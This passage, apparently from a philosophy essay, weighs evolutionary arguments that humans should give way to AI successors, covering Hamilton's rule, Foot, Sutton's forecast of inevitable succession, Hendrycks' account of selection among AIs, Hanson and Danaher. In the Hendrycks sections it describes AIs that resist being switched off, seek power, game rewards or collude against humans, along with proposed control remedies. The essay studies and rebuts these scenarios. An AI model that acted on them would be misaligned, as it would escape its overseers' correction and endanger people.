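Two other critics doubted Richards's account of how altruism evolved. Laurence Thomas pointed out that an altruist among egoists will do badly, and Roger Trigg doubted that evolution could make us care about strangers who can never help us in return. Richards replies to Thomas that he has stipulated a history in which altruists evolved together, and that an act that benefited the person doing it wouldn't be altruistic anyway. He replies to Trigg that everyday kindness requires little sacrifice, and notes that Scrooge, not the kindly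 Bob Cratchit, came to a "genetic dead end". He also thinks people have learned through culture and reasoning to extend their concern from relatives and neighbours to all of humanity.

If Richards is right, whether humans would have to give way depends partly on who belongs to the community, which he leaves to culture. A culture could admit machines, and its members would then owe them some concern. But he also says members should learn that their own needs count exactly as much as other people's. Hughes had raised the case of a wife whose husband treats her as a slave, where a duty of altruism seems to require her to stay. Richards answers that she belongs to the community too, and ought to protect the rights of abused members, including herself, so she may leave. Humans told to disappear for the good of a community they share with machines would be in a similar position.

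Richards judges acts by their motives, so his theory gives successionists no grounds for claiming that humans must give way, even if the machines would gain so much that the community as a whole would be better off. In his view, an Inca priest who sacrifices a girl every year because he sincerely believes it protects his people acts morally, even though he is wrong about what protects them. Richards likewise says that neither side in the dispute over abortion need be acting immorally, since both may be guided by concern for the community. It follows that someone who handed the world to machines out of sincere concern would be acting morally, and so would someone who sincerely fought to stop her. If humans were obliged to give way, the second person would be doing wrong.

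If the culture leaves machines out, his natural history supports resisting them. He suggests that small kindnesses held early human groups together "against competing tribes". Hendrycks makes the same point about chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and are vicious towards other troops. Hendrycks expects AIs to treat one another as their own group and humans as outsiders.

### The arithmetic of helping relatives

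Richards relies partly on selection among relatives, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the arithmetic for that in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another can spread, even if helping is costly, when the animal it helps is likely to carry the same gene. Selection favours helping when

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, *C* is the number the helper loses by giving it, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Relatedness is 0.5 between parent and child and 0.125 between first cousins. A machine has no genes, so its relatedness to any human is 0.

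| Recipient | *r* | *B* | *C* | *r* × *B* | Does selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own child | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | No |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 9 | 1 | 1.125 | Yes |
| Machine successor | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Machine successor | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | No |

A large enough benefit can make up for a distant relationship, as with the cousin, but no benefit can make up for having no relationship. Hendrycks applies this in the other direction, to whether AIs would evolve to care for us. He notes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. (He states the inequality the wrong way round. Cost divided by benefit has to be *smaller* than relatedness. His conclusion still holds.)

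The result for machines holds only if helping leaves the helper worse off. If the helper gets something back, selection can favour helping a stranger. People could therefore do well by trading with machines while people still have something to offer, though Hendrycks doubts that this would last. He compares it to our relations with ravens, with which we rarely cooperate. People who accepted extinction, however, would not survive to receive anything in return.

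Unlike a machine, a child whose parents have had a few dozen of her genes edited is still related to them by very nearly 0.5, so selection would favour their sacrifices for her much as it does for any other child. Her relatedness would fall towards that of a machine only if engineers rewrote most of her genome. But selection would not favour people in general making way for other people's enhanced children.

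If we ought to do whatever selection favours, then we ought not to give way to machines. But the same reasoning would rule out too much. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so a random stranger, like a machine, has a relatedness of about 0. If Hamilton's rule were a guide to duty, nobody would have a reason to risk anything to pull a stranger out of a river, and adoptive parents would be making a mistake. The rule helps explain why some kinds of helping evolved, but it gives us no reason to refuse to help a machine that has some other claim on us.

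### Inheriting culture instead of genes

Moravec would say that genes are the wrong thing to count, because machines will inherit our culture. Biologists and anthropologists have long studied culture as a second system of inheritance, in which people learn ideas from one another and some ideas spread better than others. So we can ask whether a cultural version of Hamilton's rule would favour sacrifices for machines.

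For this we need to know what relatedness measures. Roughly, it is how much likelier than average the recipient is to share the helper's trait, as a fraction of the most it could be:

*r* = (recipient's chance − average chance) / (1 − average chance)

Suppose both of a parent's copies of a gene are a variant that makes up 30% of the copies in the population. One of the child's two copies comes from that parent, and the other has a 30% chance of being the same variant. A copy drawn at random from the child is therefore the variant with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so *r* is (0.65 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.5, the standard value for parent and child.

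If 30% of people hold a belief, a pupil who has a 65% chance of picking it up from a teacher who holds it has a relatedness to him, for that belief, of (0.65 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.5, the same as a child's to a parent. A machine trained on everybody's writing, which expresses the belief 30% of the time, has a relatedness to the teacher of (0.3 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0. Because it inherits equally from everyone, it is no closer to him than a random stranger is. The figure would be higher if the machine were trained only on the teacher's letters, or if the comparison population included machines built by aliens from alien books.

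Culture also has no single relatedness figure. Most genes pass from parent to child at the same rate, so a relatedness of 0.5 applies to nearly all of them. But a machine might have learned all of Euclid's geometry and none of our fondness for grandchildren, so its relatedness to us would be high for one and low for the other. Choosing one number for culture requires deciding which parts of it matter most, and the rule doesn't specify how to do that.

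Hamilton's rule also requires losses and gains to be measured in the same units, but a woman who gives up having children to spread a teaching loses offspring and gains believers. If we count only copies of ideas, we can calculate which ideas will spread. The belief that humans should give way might spread widely if machines copied it and the people who held it built more machines. That wouldn't give anyone a duty to act on it, since a chain letter might spread widely too.

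Successionists are right that something of ours could survive in machines, and many people would be glad of it. But passing on an idea, unlike ceding territory, doesn't mean losing it. Machines can inherit all our mathematics and music while we go on using both, so cultural inheritance on its own doesn't require humans to give way.

### The standards of a life form

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson also base judgments about how to live on facts about living things, but they start from how naturalists describe a species, not from counting copies of anything. The sentence "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" describes the mayfly's form of life rather than what most mayflies do, since most die too early to breed. Foot and Thompson consider an individual defective if it falls short of its species' form of life. A wolf that shares the kill without joining the hunt is defective in this sense,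 even if it eats well.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argues that moral judgments about people work similarly. Humans need to be able to rely on one another, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect of will, much as an owl with poor night vision has a defect of sight. Her example is the explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. Miklouho-Maclay could have photographed the man while he slept, apparently without harm, but he kept his word.

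Foot distinguishes this from natural selection. An adaptation is defined by the history of the species, whereas she is interested in the part a trait plays in the lives its members lead now. Her theory is therefore evolutionary only in a loose sense, though people who argue from what is natural for humans often have something like it in mind.

A theory on which each living thing is good or defective by the standards of its own life form offers successionists very little. A human would be judged by human standards, and a successor, if it has a life form at all, by its own. A human who thinks more slowly than a machine is no more a defective machine than an oak is a defective wolf, so the comparison gives her no reason to step aside.

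A successionist could argue that giving way is part of the normal pattern in some life forms. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and the octopus in Minsky's example stops eating. Perhaps humans, likewise, are creatures that build their successors and then depart. But the claim about salmon describes what generations of salmon have done, and no generation of humans has ever stepped aside for its machines. "Humans build successors and depart" could therefore only be a proposal about how people should live from now on, and whoever made it would need to give reasons for it.

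Foot's theory also gives people no clear duty to keep the species going, though it gives them good grounds for continuing to live human lives. She doesn't regard people who choose not to have children as defective, since they may have good reasons to live differently. If everyone made that choice for good reasons, humanity would end without anyone having failed by her standards.

There is also some doubt about how far a species' form of life gives its members reasons to act. The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It might wonder why it should hunt with the pack when it could doze and still eat, and hearing that wolves hunt together needn't satisfy it. Foot can answer that reasoning about how to act is itself part of the human form of life. But if McDowell's doubt is sound, it also applies to a successionist who claims that stepping aside is part of human nature,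 since anyone could ask why that gives her a reason to step aside.

### Evolutionary arguments for keeping humans in place

Opponents of succession also argue from evolution, and they need to meet the same standard. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, an essay on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, argues that being evolved makes a large moral difference. Physics and chemistry contain no goals, the essay says, while psychology contains many, so goals must have arisen with biology. Evolution gave living things an interest in surviving and reproducing. It also gave social animals a sense of fairness, because group members who cheated met with hostility.

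The essay then contrasts evolved agents with constructed ones. A constructed agent gets its purpose from its makers, and a well-made one cares about its own welfare only as a means of helping them. It wouldn't want to be a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), and the author concludes that we shouldn't treat it as one.

The author openly leaves aside whether any "ought" has real authority over us, and compares the essay's "ought" to an engineer's advice about which beam to use in a bridge. That is a reasonable way to talk about means and ends. But the claim that people shouldn't count a machine's suffering is a moral one, and it needs the kind of authority the author has set aside. Without that authority, the argument has the same gap as premise (3). The argument would also exclude Davidson's swamp copy of a person.

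According to the essay, a constructed agent's purpose is to maximise its makers' evolutionary fitness. A medical AI built to do that would try to talk couples out of using contraception, which few of its makers would want. The claim that a well-made machine won't want moral consideration is stronger, but it depends on how engineers design the machine. If they designed a person who was happy to be a servant and asked for nothing, it would still be wrong to hurt her. Whether any machine can suffer is an open question, and we can't answer it just by noting that the machine didn't evolve.

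The other LessWrong argument, which describes living things as self-improvement machines, avoids this mistake by using evolution only as evidence about which form of intelligence is more likely to last. It relies on the "Lindy effect", a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last much longer. On this argument, humanity is more likely to last because life has been adapting since the primordial soup, while AI has hardly begun to improve itself.

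The post illustrates this with "Ants 2.0", which are as clever as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, lay scent trails, sting predators or care for their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving no ants at all. An AI that replaced humanity might similarly lack something essential that nobody had thought to give it. The post suggests this might be the right balance between stability and change, since an AI too cautious about altering itself would stagnate and one too eager might ruin itself.

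This argument doesn't need a bridge premise, because it addresses someone who already wants intelligence to flourish, whatever its form, but its evidence is weak. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that within many groups of organisms, a lineage's chance of dying out hardly depends on how long it has lasted, contrary to what the Lindy effect predicts. And since every living lineage is equally old, the Lindy effect would also favour many species that are about to disappear. The ant example is a better argument, because it shows that a cleverer replacement can fail where the original would have survived, and that nobody could then undo the mistake.

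That is a good reason not to let machines replace us while we know so little about how they would manage alone. But it could weaken if machines operated, repaired and improved themselves without human help for several centuries. The Lindy effect would then begin to count in their favour, and someone who cared only about the survival of intelligence would have less reason to prefer humans.

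## Whether an inevitable succession must be accepted

Some successionists argue, without appealing to a theory of duty, that machines will take over whatever anyone thinks about it, so people had better accept it. Even if the forecast is right, the advice could be bad, so the two need to be tested separately.

### Sutton's forecast

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave his reasons in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. He thinks succession is inevitable because of four claims:

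1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The successors could be digital minds or humans augmented with AI, and Sutton says the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four claims and the conclusion.

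Sutton then encouraged people to feel positive about the succession. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would count success as a triumph for science and the humanities. He also described four great stages of the universe: dust, stars, life and designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have intelligent children. Designers who understand an intelligence can change it as they like, and the beings they design could design others without replication.

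This may well be an important change, but as with the major transitions in biology, the earlier stages didn't make way for the later ones. Dust still exists, and nearly all life on Earth depends on a star. Sutton may also be too confident that AI is designed in his sense. Hendrycks points out that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them, because the systems pick up abilities that nobody planned or foresaw. A company that trains such a system is more like the parents in Sutton's account than the designers.

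Sutton leaves open how people should feel about the forecast. They can regard the machines as offspring and be proud, or decide that the machines are "not us" and be horrified. He says "It's our choice", though he finds it strange that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. He also wants any change to be voluntary.

Patel wasn't reassured by the idea that AIs might be our kin. He said Nazis were human too, and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Wanting change isn't enough either, since a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Patel would try to give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, much as parents teach their children values without planning their careers.

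Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the future, and that insisting it go one's own way is "kind of aggressive", because people who want different futures will come into conflict. He would rather people worked on local goals, such as looking after their families. But that objection applies at least as much to the people building the machines. A company that builds a superintelligence helps decide the future of eight billion people who disagree about what it should be, and whose families will be affected. If change ought to be voluntary, those people need some way to refuse it.

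### Testing the four claims

"Inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that rests on four claims. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Succession could also happen in some other way, so 66% would be a minimum, but an outcome can be likely without being inevitable. To be 99% sure of all four claims, Sutton would need to be about 99.7% sure of each, given the ones before it.

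To restrain AI, the governments that control the leading companies and the supply of advanced chips would need to agree on that one subject. Humanity has no single view of how to run the world, but restraining AI wouldn't require one. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such shared view, yet they worked together to help eradicate smallpox and signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons.

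Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk joined them. President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a divided Congress and thought global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Companies are also reluctant to slow down first, because rivals can use every week of delay to win over their customers and researchers (Rodriguez, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

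Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also wanted the US government to have the power to halt dangerous models, and that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It adds that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. A US slowdown may not require China's agreement at first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely.

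However, a six-week delay falls far short of preventing succession. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The year's events suggest that people can affect when AI is developed, but they are much weaker evidence that people could hold it back permanently.

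Sutton could add that any agreement would have to last, whereas succession might need only one lapse. If an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing in each decade, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving a century and a tiny chance of surviving a thousand years. This is a good reason to doubt that humans can prevent succession forever. But on the same assumption, the collapse comes on average in the tenth decade, after several generations have lived in a human world.

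The claim that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works is plausible, because brains show that matter can be intelligent and "eventually" sets no deadline. Sutton is less certain about dates, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had put the chance of something resembling AI with general human abilities at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. His conclusion may not need this claim, since companies might build a machine that outthinks people without ever understanding how it works.

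Human-level intelligence doesn't look like a natural stopping point either. Patel mentioned that the program AlphaGo was already better than any human at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero was better still. So whether researchers stop there depends mostly on whether they choose to or are made to, which again raises the question of whether people can agree.

The claim that the most intelligent beings gain power is more doubtful. It isn't reliably true among humans, since the physicists who built the first atomic bombs didn't get to decide where to drop them. Comparing species gives Sutton more support. As Hendrycks notes, tigers and gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on us. Rifat reports that when Sutton spoke in 2023, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said the historical record had virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.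 That seems too optimistic, since human hunters may well have helped to kill off the mastodons. But humans gained power partly because they wanted food, land and safety, and an intelligent machine might not want such things. Sutton therefore needs some reason to expect machines to seek power.

### Selection among machines

Hendrycks offers such a reason, arguing that AIs are likely to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes.

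- **Variation.** There will probably be many different AIs, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them.
- **Retention.** Developers can modify an existing system, reuse its training data or imitate a competitor's, so later AIs will resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of AI will spread more than others, as web browsers have. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

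People adopt AIs that are useful to them, but they may also adopt ones that only seem useful. AIs that are awkward to switch off will also tend to outlast those that aren't. So AIs could come to seek power without anybody intending it, if the ones that seek power are the ones that stay in use.

These conditions imply that there will be some selection among AIs, but not that it will be strong enough to defeat human control. Hendrycks says the strength of selection depends on how quickly AIs adapt, how varied they are, and how fiercely companies and countries compete. He says unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition and "thwart natural selection". His forecast therefore depends on how people behave, which is why he spends much of the paper on remedies.

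Hendrycks recommends using several methods of shaping AI behaviour at once, because each has weaknesses. Developers can reward AIs for good behaviour during training, though rewards can backfire. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and was later found to be pushing children in to rescue them. Developers could also have an AI simulate a parliament of moral theories, with more delegates for the theories that people find more likely. Utilitarian delegates who wanted to replace humans with happier machines would then have to bargain with Kantian delegates who opposed this. Another proposal is an "artificial conscience", a separate part of the system that blocks immoral actions.

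Other remedies work on many AIs at once. AIs and humans could band together against any AI that tried to seize power, and governments could require approval for AI systems as they do for new aircraft. Hendrycks also urges countries to cooperate to remove the pressure to compete. He wants people to avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, so that humans remain free to restrain them. That last proposal would be hard to defend if the AIs could suffer, but he also advises against building AIs that can, which seems like better advice.

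Hendrycks admits that none of this guarantees safety. For example, AIs that band together might collude against humans. But the remedies still count against inevitability if they give humans some chance of avoiding succession.

### If the forecast is right

If succession is inevitable, that could mean that machines will take over *whatever people do*, or *because of what people will do*. Only the first makes resistance impossible, and Sutton's argument mostly supports the second, since it relies on people failing to agree. Being able to predict people's choices doesn't excuse those choices, just as the near certainty that some people will commit murder next year doesn't excuse the murderers.

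If resistance is impossible, nobody has a duty to resist. This follows from the principle that "ought implies can," which philosophers usually trace to Kant. But the principle only removes duties. A doctor who can't save a patient has no duty to save him, and she doesn't acquire a duty to hasten his death. If machines will take over no matter what people do, they will do so without help, so the inevitability of the takeover is no reason to assist them.

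The excuse that nobody can stop succession also has limits. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined a man who promises to meet a friend at six but goes to a film across town at five. By six he can't make the meeting, yet it still seems that he ought to be there. Likewise, people who had knowingly made succession unstoppable couldn't use this excuse to escape blame.

The certainty of an end does not give anyone a duty to bring it forward. People have no duty to die today just because they will die eventually. The Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for people in about a billion years, but that is no reason to stop having children now.

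The timing of succession can matter even to someone who looks forward to it. Hendrycks points out that people who hope to fill the universe with intelligence would lose at most a few colonised galaxies for each year of delay, but could lose everything by rushing and getting it wrong.

People may also be able to influence how succession happens and who the successors are, including whether they are conscious and whether humans live on beside them. Sutton's forecast includes augmented humans, who might be our great-grandchildren, and letting them take over would be much like how each generation gives way to the next. Sutton agrees that we should try to make the future good. According to Rifat, the participants in the 2023 discussion agreed that individual decisions can have consequences.

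### Forecasts about one's own decisions

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar mistake called the "idle argument": if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there's no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. Similarly, if machines are going to take over, that may be only because people will keep building them. Someone deciding whether to build them can't treat that decision as already settled.

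Suppose each of five AI companies will hold back if it expects the other four to do so, and will race otherwise. A forecast that all five will race will come true if they all believe it, and so will a forecast that all five will hold back. The companies therefore can't use accuracy to choose which forecast to make true.

Real companies may be tempted to race even when their rivals hold back. In that case a hopeful forecast won't be enough, and they would need a law that penalizes racing. But people also decide whether to pass such a law.

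Sutton takes part in that decision himself. BetaKit reports that in a 2025 speech he criticised calls to pause AI or limit its computing power as "centralized control" driven by fear, and favoured "decentralized cooperation". So he both predicts that humanity won't unite to control AI and argues that it shouldn't. He may be right that central control would be dangerous. But if that argument persuades people not to coordinate, their failure to do so won't show that succession was inevitable.

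Karl Popper criticised "moral futurism", the idea that whatever is going to prevail must be right. He thought it was only "might is right" applied to future might. Someone in France in 1940 who was sure Germany would win the war had no duty to collaborate, and would have had none even if Germany had won.

Sutton gives a reason other than inevitability for accepting even human extinction. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay whose author asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He said he thought it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That is a claim about what would make the universe better, and it would need a defence whether or not succession was inevitable.

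### The harm of futile resistance

Successionists can rightly reply that futile resistance may do harm. Many theories of just war require a reasonable chance of success, because a hopeless war kills people for nothing. The leaders of a besieged town that can't hold out may owe it to the town's children to surrender. If machines were certain to win, people who attacked them might get others killed, or make enemies of successors who would otherwise have treated humans well. Even a peaceful slowdown could do harm if careful developers stopped and careless ones didn't.

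If succession seems inevitable, humans could have a duty not to resist it, depending on how much harm resistance would do and what it might achieve. Suppose resisting would kill a million people, and success would save eight billion who would otherwise die. If we simply count lives, resistance is worthwhile when its chance of success is better than one in 8,000. A forecaster who is 99% sure that the machines will win still gives humans a one in 100 chance, which is far higher. The result would be different if the successors were likely to be kind, or if a war with them would kill billions.

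The duty would also rule out only harmful kinds of resistance. Blowing up a data centre might be futile and get people killed, but that is no reason to stop raising children or to hand over control early. So the reply supports at most the mildest form of giving way, and only while resisting would do more harm than good.

Evolution plays no part in this reasoning. The town's leaders would have the same reason to surrender if the besiegers were their own cousins. If the besiegers planned to kill everyone who surrendered, that reason would disappear, however highly evolved they were.

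## Whether evolution discredits a preference for humans

Unlike the arguments so far, which offer people reasons to step aside, a subtler argument from evolution is meant to discredit one of their reasons for refusing. Many people want humans to carry on simply because they are humans, and Larry Page treated that wish as a prejudice when he called Elon Musk a speciesist. If evolution shows that Page was right, anyone who rejects a more capable successor will need a better reason than loyalty to humans.

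### Darwin and the special species

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. Singer argues instead that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, so a pig's pain counts as much as an equally bad pain in a person. Equal consideration doesn't require identical treatment, since pigs lack some human interests, such as an interest in voting.

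James Rachels connected this idea to Darwin in *Created from Animals* (1990). People had thought that humans had a special worth because God made them in his image, or because only they could reason. Darwin explained human origins without appealing to God, and if humans descend from other animals, their mental abilities probably differ from those of their relatives only in degree. Rachels thought Darwin had undermined the reasons for the old belief, though he didn't claim that moral conclusions follow from biology by logic alone. This use of evolution is more modest than Spencer's and needs no definition of "good". In place of the old belief, Rachels proposed judging individuals by their own characteristics and not by the group they belong to.

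One could answer that species membership matters because of the abilities that usually come with it. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, François Jaquet says the main objection is that any such ability is missing in some humans or present in some animals. A newborn baby, for instance, reasons less well than an adult chimpanzee. Jaquet also objects that, even without such overlaps, a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature, so someone who thinks reasoning matters should favour whoever can reason.

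Singer's principle has its own weakness. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet credits the objection to Shelly Kagan. If the principle means that similar interests always count equally, whoever has them, it conflicts with what many people think, which is that a torturer's wish to avoid pain counts for less than his victim's. If it means that similar interests count equally unless there is a relevant difference between the individuals, a speciesist can say that species *is* a relevant difference, and the principle gives her no reason to change her mind. Singer accepts the first reading and rejects the apparent counterexamples.

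Suppose Singer and Rachels are right anyway. A machine that could suffer would then have a claim on us, and we couldn't dismiss that claim because the machine isn't human. But evolution would have little to do with this. Machines don't share our ancestry, so the continuity between humans and apes has no bearing on them. A conscious visitor from another planet or Davidson's swamp copy would have the same claim as a conscious machine. Their view also wouldn't give a successor species special status, since it holds that no species is morally special.

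The charge of speciesism also doesn't apply to most of the reasons people have for refusing to be replaced. We can test whether an objection is speciesist by asking whether the same person would make it if the newcomers were human. Musk worried that digital minds might destroy everything people care about, and presumably he would worry as much about a human army that might do the same.

### What the Neanderthals could have said

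Another argument appeals to precedent. Our species spread across the world while other kinds of human, such as the Neanderthals, disappeared. According to this argument, we benefited from their replacement, so we can't object when successors replace us.

The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and researchers still disagree about the roles of competition with our ancestors, climate and the small size of Neanderthal groups. Neanderthals also had children with our ancestors, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. Because the Neanderthals partly merged with the newcomers, their disappearance is a poor model for the arrival of machines that couldn't have children with humans.

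Suppose the worst, that our ancestors killed all the Neanderthals. If that was wrong, we have a reason not to let it happen again. If it wasn't, because everybody may fight for their own side in a struggle between species, then the Neanderthals were entitled to fight back, and we are entitled to resist our successors.

Whatever force the argument has comes from our dislike of hypocrisy. A burglar who complains about being burgled invites ridicule, but he may still lock his door, and the second burglar still does wrong. In this case, the people who would have to give way are the burglar's descendants, some 1,500 generations later. Almost every country belongs to people whose ancestors took land from somebody else, and nobody concludes that they must let the next invader in.

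John Harris is grateful to the ape who didn't preserve herself at our expense. His gratitude is more appealing because she was our ancestor, not our rival. Successionists would therefore do better to compare machines to our children.

### Hanson's descendants

Moravec called the machines "mind children", and the economist Robin Hanson builds on this comparison in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He compares AIs to people who might one day live in space. Once those people existed, people on Earth might sensibly side with Earth against them. But he argues that the two groups don't yet exist as rivals and both would be our descendants, so evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to either. Hanson thinks the same holds for AIs, which he sees as descendants who spread into the space of possible minds instead of physical space.

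In another post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that evolved things are robustly wary of rivals who live at the same time, even similar ones, and robustly indulgent of their descendants, even strange ones. He means "descendant" literally. On his view, selection can act on anything that varies and passes on its features, and human evolution has for hundreds of thousands of years run mostly on something other than DNA. He therefore calls an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange "a huge evolutionary mistake" (quoted in *Are AIs really our descendants?*, 2024).

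That post, from a blog about cultural evolution, accuses Hanson of missing the basic distinction between genetic and cultural inheritance. At the least, he needs to say which he means. AIs aren't genetic descendants of humans, as the Hamilton's rule calculation showed. They may be cultural descendants, but instincts to indulge descendants evolved mostly in animals that had little culture to pass on. Hanson therefore has to apply an instinct that came from genetic evolution to descendants that are only cultural.

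Something can be an "evolutionary mistake", as using contraception is, without being a mistake in any sense that should worry us. If Hanson means only that hostility to AIs would reduce the number of our cultural descendants, someone can agree and still be hostile.

Another problem with the comparison with rivals is that AIs, once they exist, will live alongside the people who built them. They will compete with those people for electricity, land and power, which makes them rivals by Hanson's own description. Human children sometimes compete with their parents too, but they start out helpless, grow up over two decades and usually come to love the people who raised them.

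If machines really were our children, we would owe them a great deal. Parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world with needs. But parents aren't obliged to give up their lives for their children, or to hand over their homes while they still live in them. A grown son who told his mother she was obsolete would get little sympathy, even if he were much cleverer than she was. And nobody has a duty to have children, so people can avoid these obligations by not building machines that have needs.

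Some people do want machines to take the place of children. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Laura Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host, as one guest paraphrased him, marvelled that his was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. That would be one of the four kinds of giving way, but the host was describing it as good luck rather than a duty.

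### Danaher's artificial offspring

The most careful case for such children comes from John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He means machines that think and value much as humans do but are less fragile, like Lieutenant Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. His argument has five steps:

1. The lives that continue after we die are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
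2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make such later lives more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological ones to provide later lives of the right kind.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

The first step is a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. He asks us to imagine living out a normal life, knowing that an asteroid will destroy all human life 30 days after our death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would make much of what we do seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer that nobody would be left to use. He expects the same despair if everyone became infertile, even though nobody would die early and the people we love would be no worse off than we are. So it seems to matter to us that somebody lives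 after us, even if we have no personal tie to them.

Danaher infers that the genes of later generations aren't what matters. We want later generations to share our projects and values and to carry on our science and art, and androids could do that. They might even do it better, because they could survive long journeys through space, where there is no air and the radiation would harm us. Producing them wouldn't require anyone to be pregnant. They could also have an alarm that warned them of damage without causing pain.

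Danaher repeats the asteroid case with a next generation made up entirely of androids, to test whether they would be acceptable successors. He expects readers to be just as upset at the androids' destruction. Perhaps they would be, but this shows only that androids are better than nobody. To find out whether they are as good as human descendants, we should ask how people would feel if everyone became infertile and androids were on the way. Many would be somewhat relieved that androids were coming, and many would still grieve.

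Danaher also dismisses doubts about android consciousness too quickly. He says we can only infer from behaviour that anyone else is conscious, so we should doubt an android that behaves like a person no more than we doubt a child. But a child has the same kind of brain as we do and came about in the same way, which is further evidence that she feels what we feel. An android built to imitate people might behave like them only because it was built to.

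His fourth step works better as an argument for having both kinds of offspring. Suppose biological descendants have a 30% chance of dying out over some long period and artificial ones have a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both die out is 6% (0.3 × 0.2). Someone who cares about the continuation of what we value should therefore keep the human line going even if the machines are more likely to survive. The 6% figure no longer holds if the machines might destroy the humans, but that is a reason to be careful about building them.

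Danaher more or less agrees. He says he isn't arguing that we should give up biological reproduction, or that we are obliged, all things considered, to create artificial offspring. He allows that fears about inequality and other drawbacks might outweigh his reason for creating them. That reason is also about us, since he thinks they would make our present lives more meaningful. On his view, people who get enough meaning from their grandchildren would do nothing wrong by not creating artificial offspring.

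### How debunking arguments work

Someone could reply to all this that we care about human children only because selection made us care. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that such replies take:

- **Causal premise.** Evolution explains why people believe some claim about value.
- **Epistemic premise.** Evolution is not a process that tracks the truth about value.
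- **Conclusion.** So people are not justified in believing the claim.

The causal premise has to be strong, because every belief has causes and most of them don't discredit it. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is true, Marx may have later found good reasons for his view. The disease would discredit his view only if it explained it so fully that good reasons played no part. Someone who learned that she had formed a belief by flipping a coin, for example, could hardly go on holding it.

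Kahane says that debunking a belief removes its justification without showing that the belief is false, or that anyone would be justified in believing the opposite. Suppose a woman who has not yet consulted her feelings thinks it 50% likely that humans matter more than other beings. Then she notices a strong feeling that they do. If selection would have given her that feeling with a probability of 95% whether or not it was correct, the feeling is no evidence either way, and she should stay at 50% rather than drop to zero.

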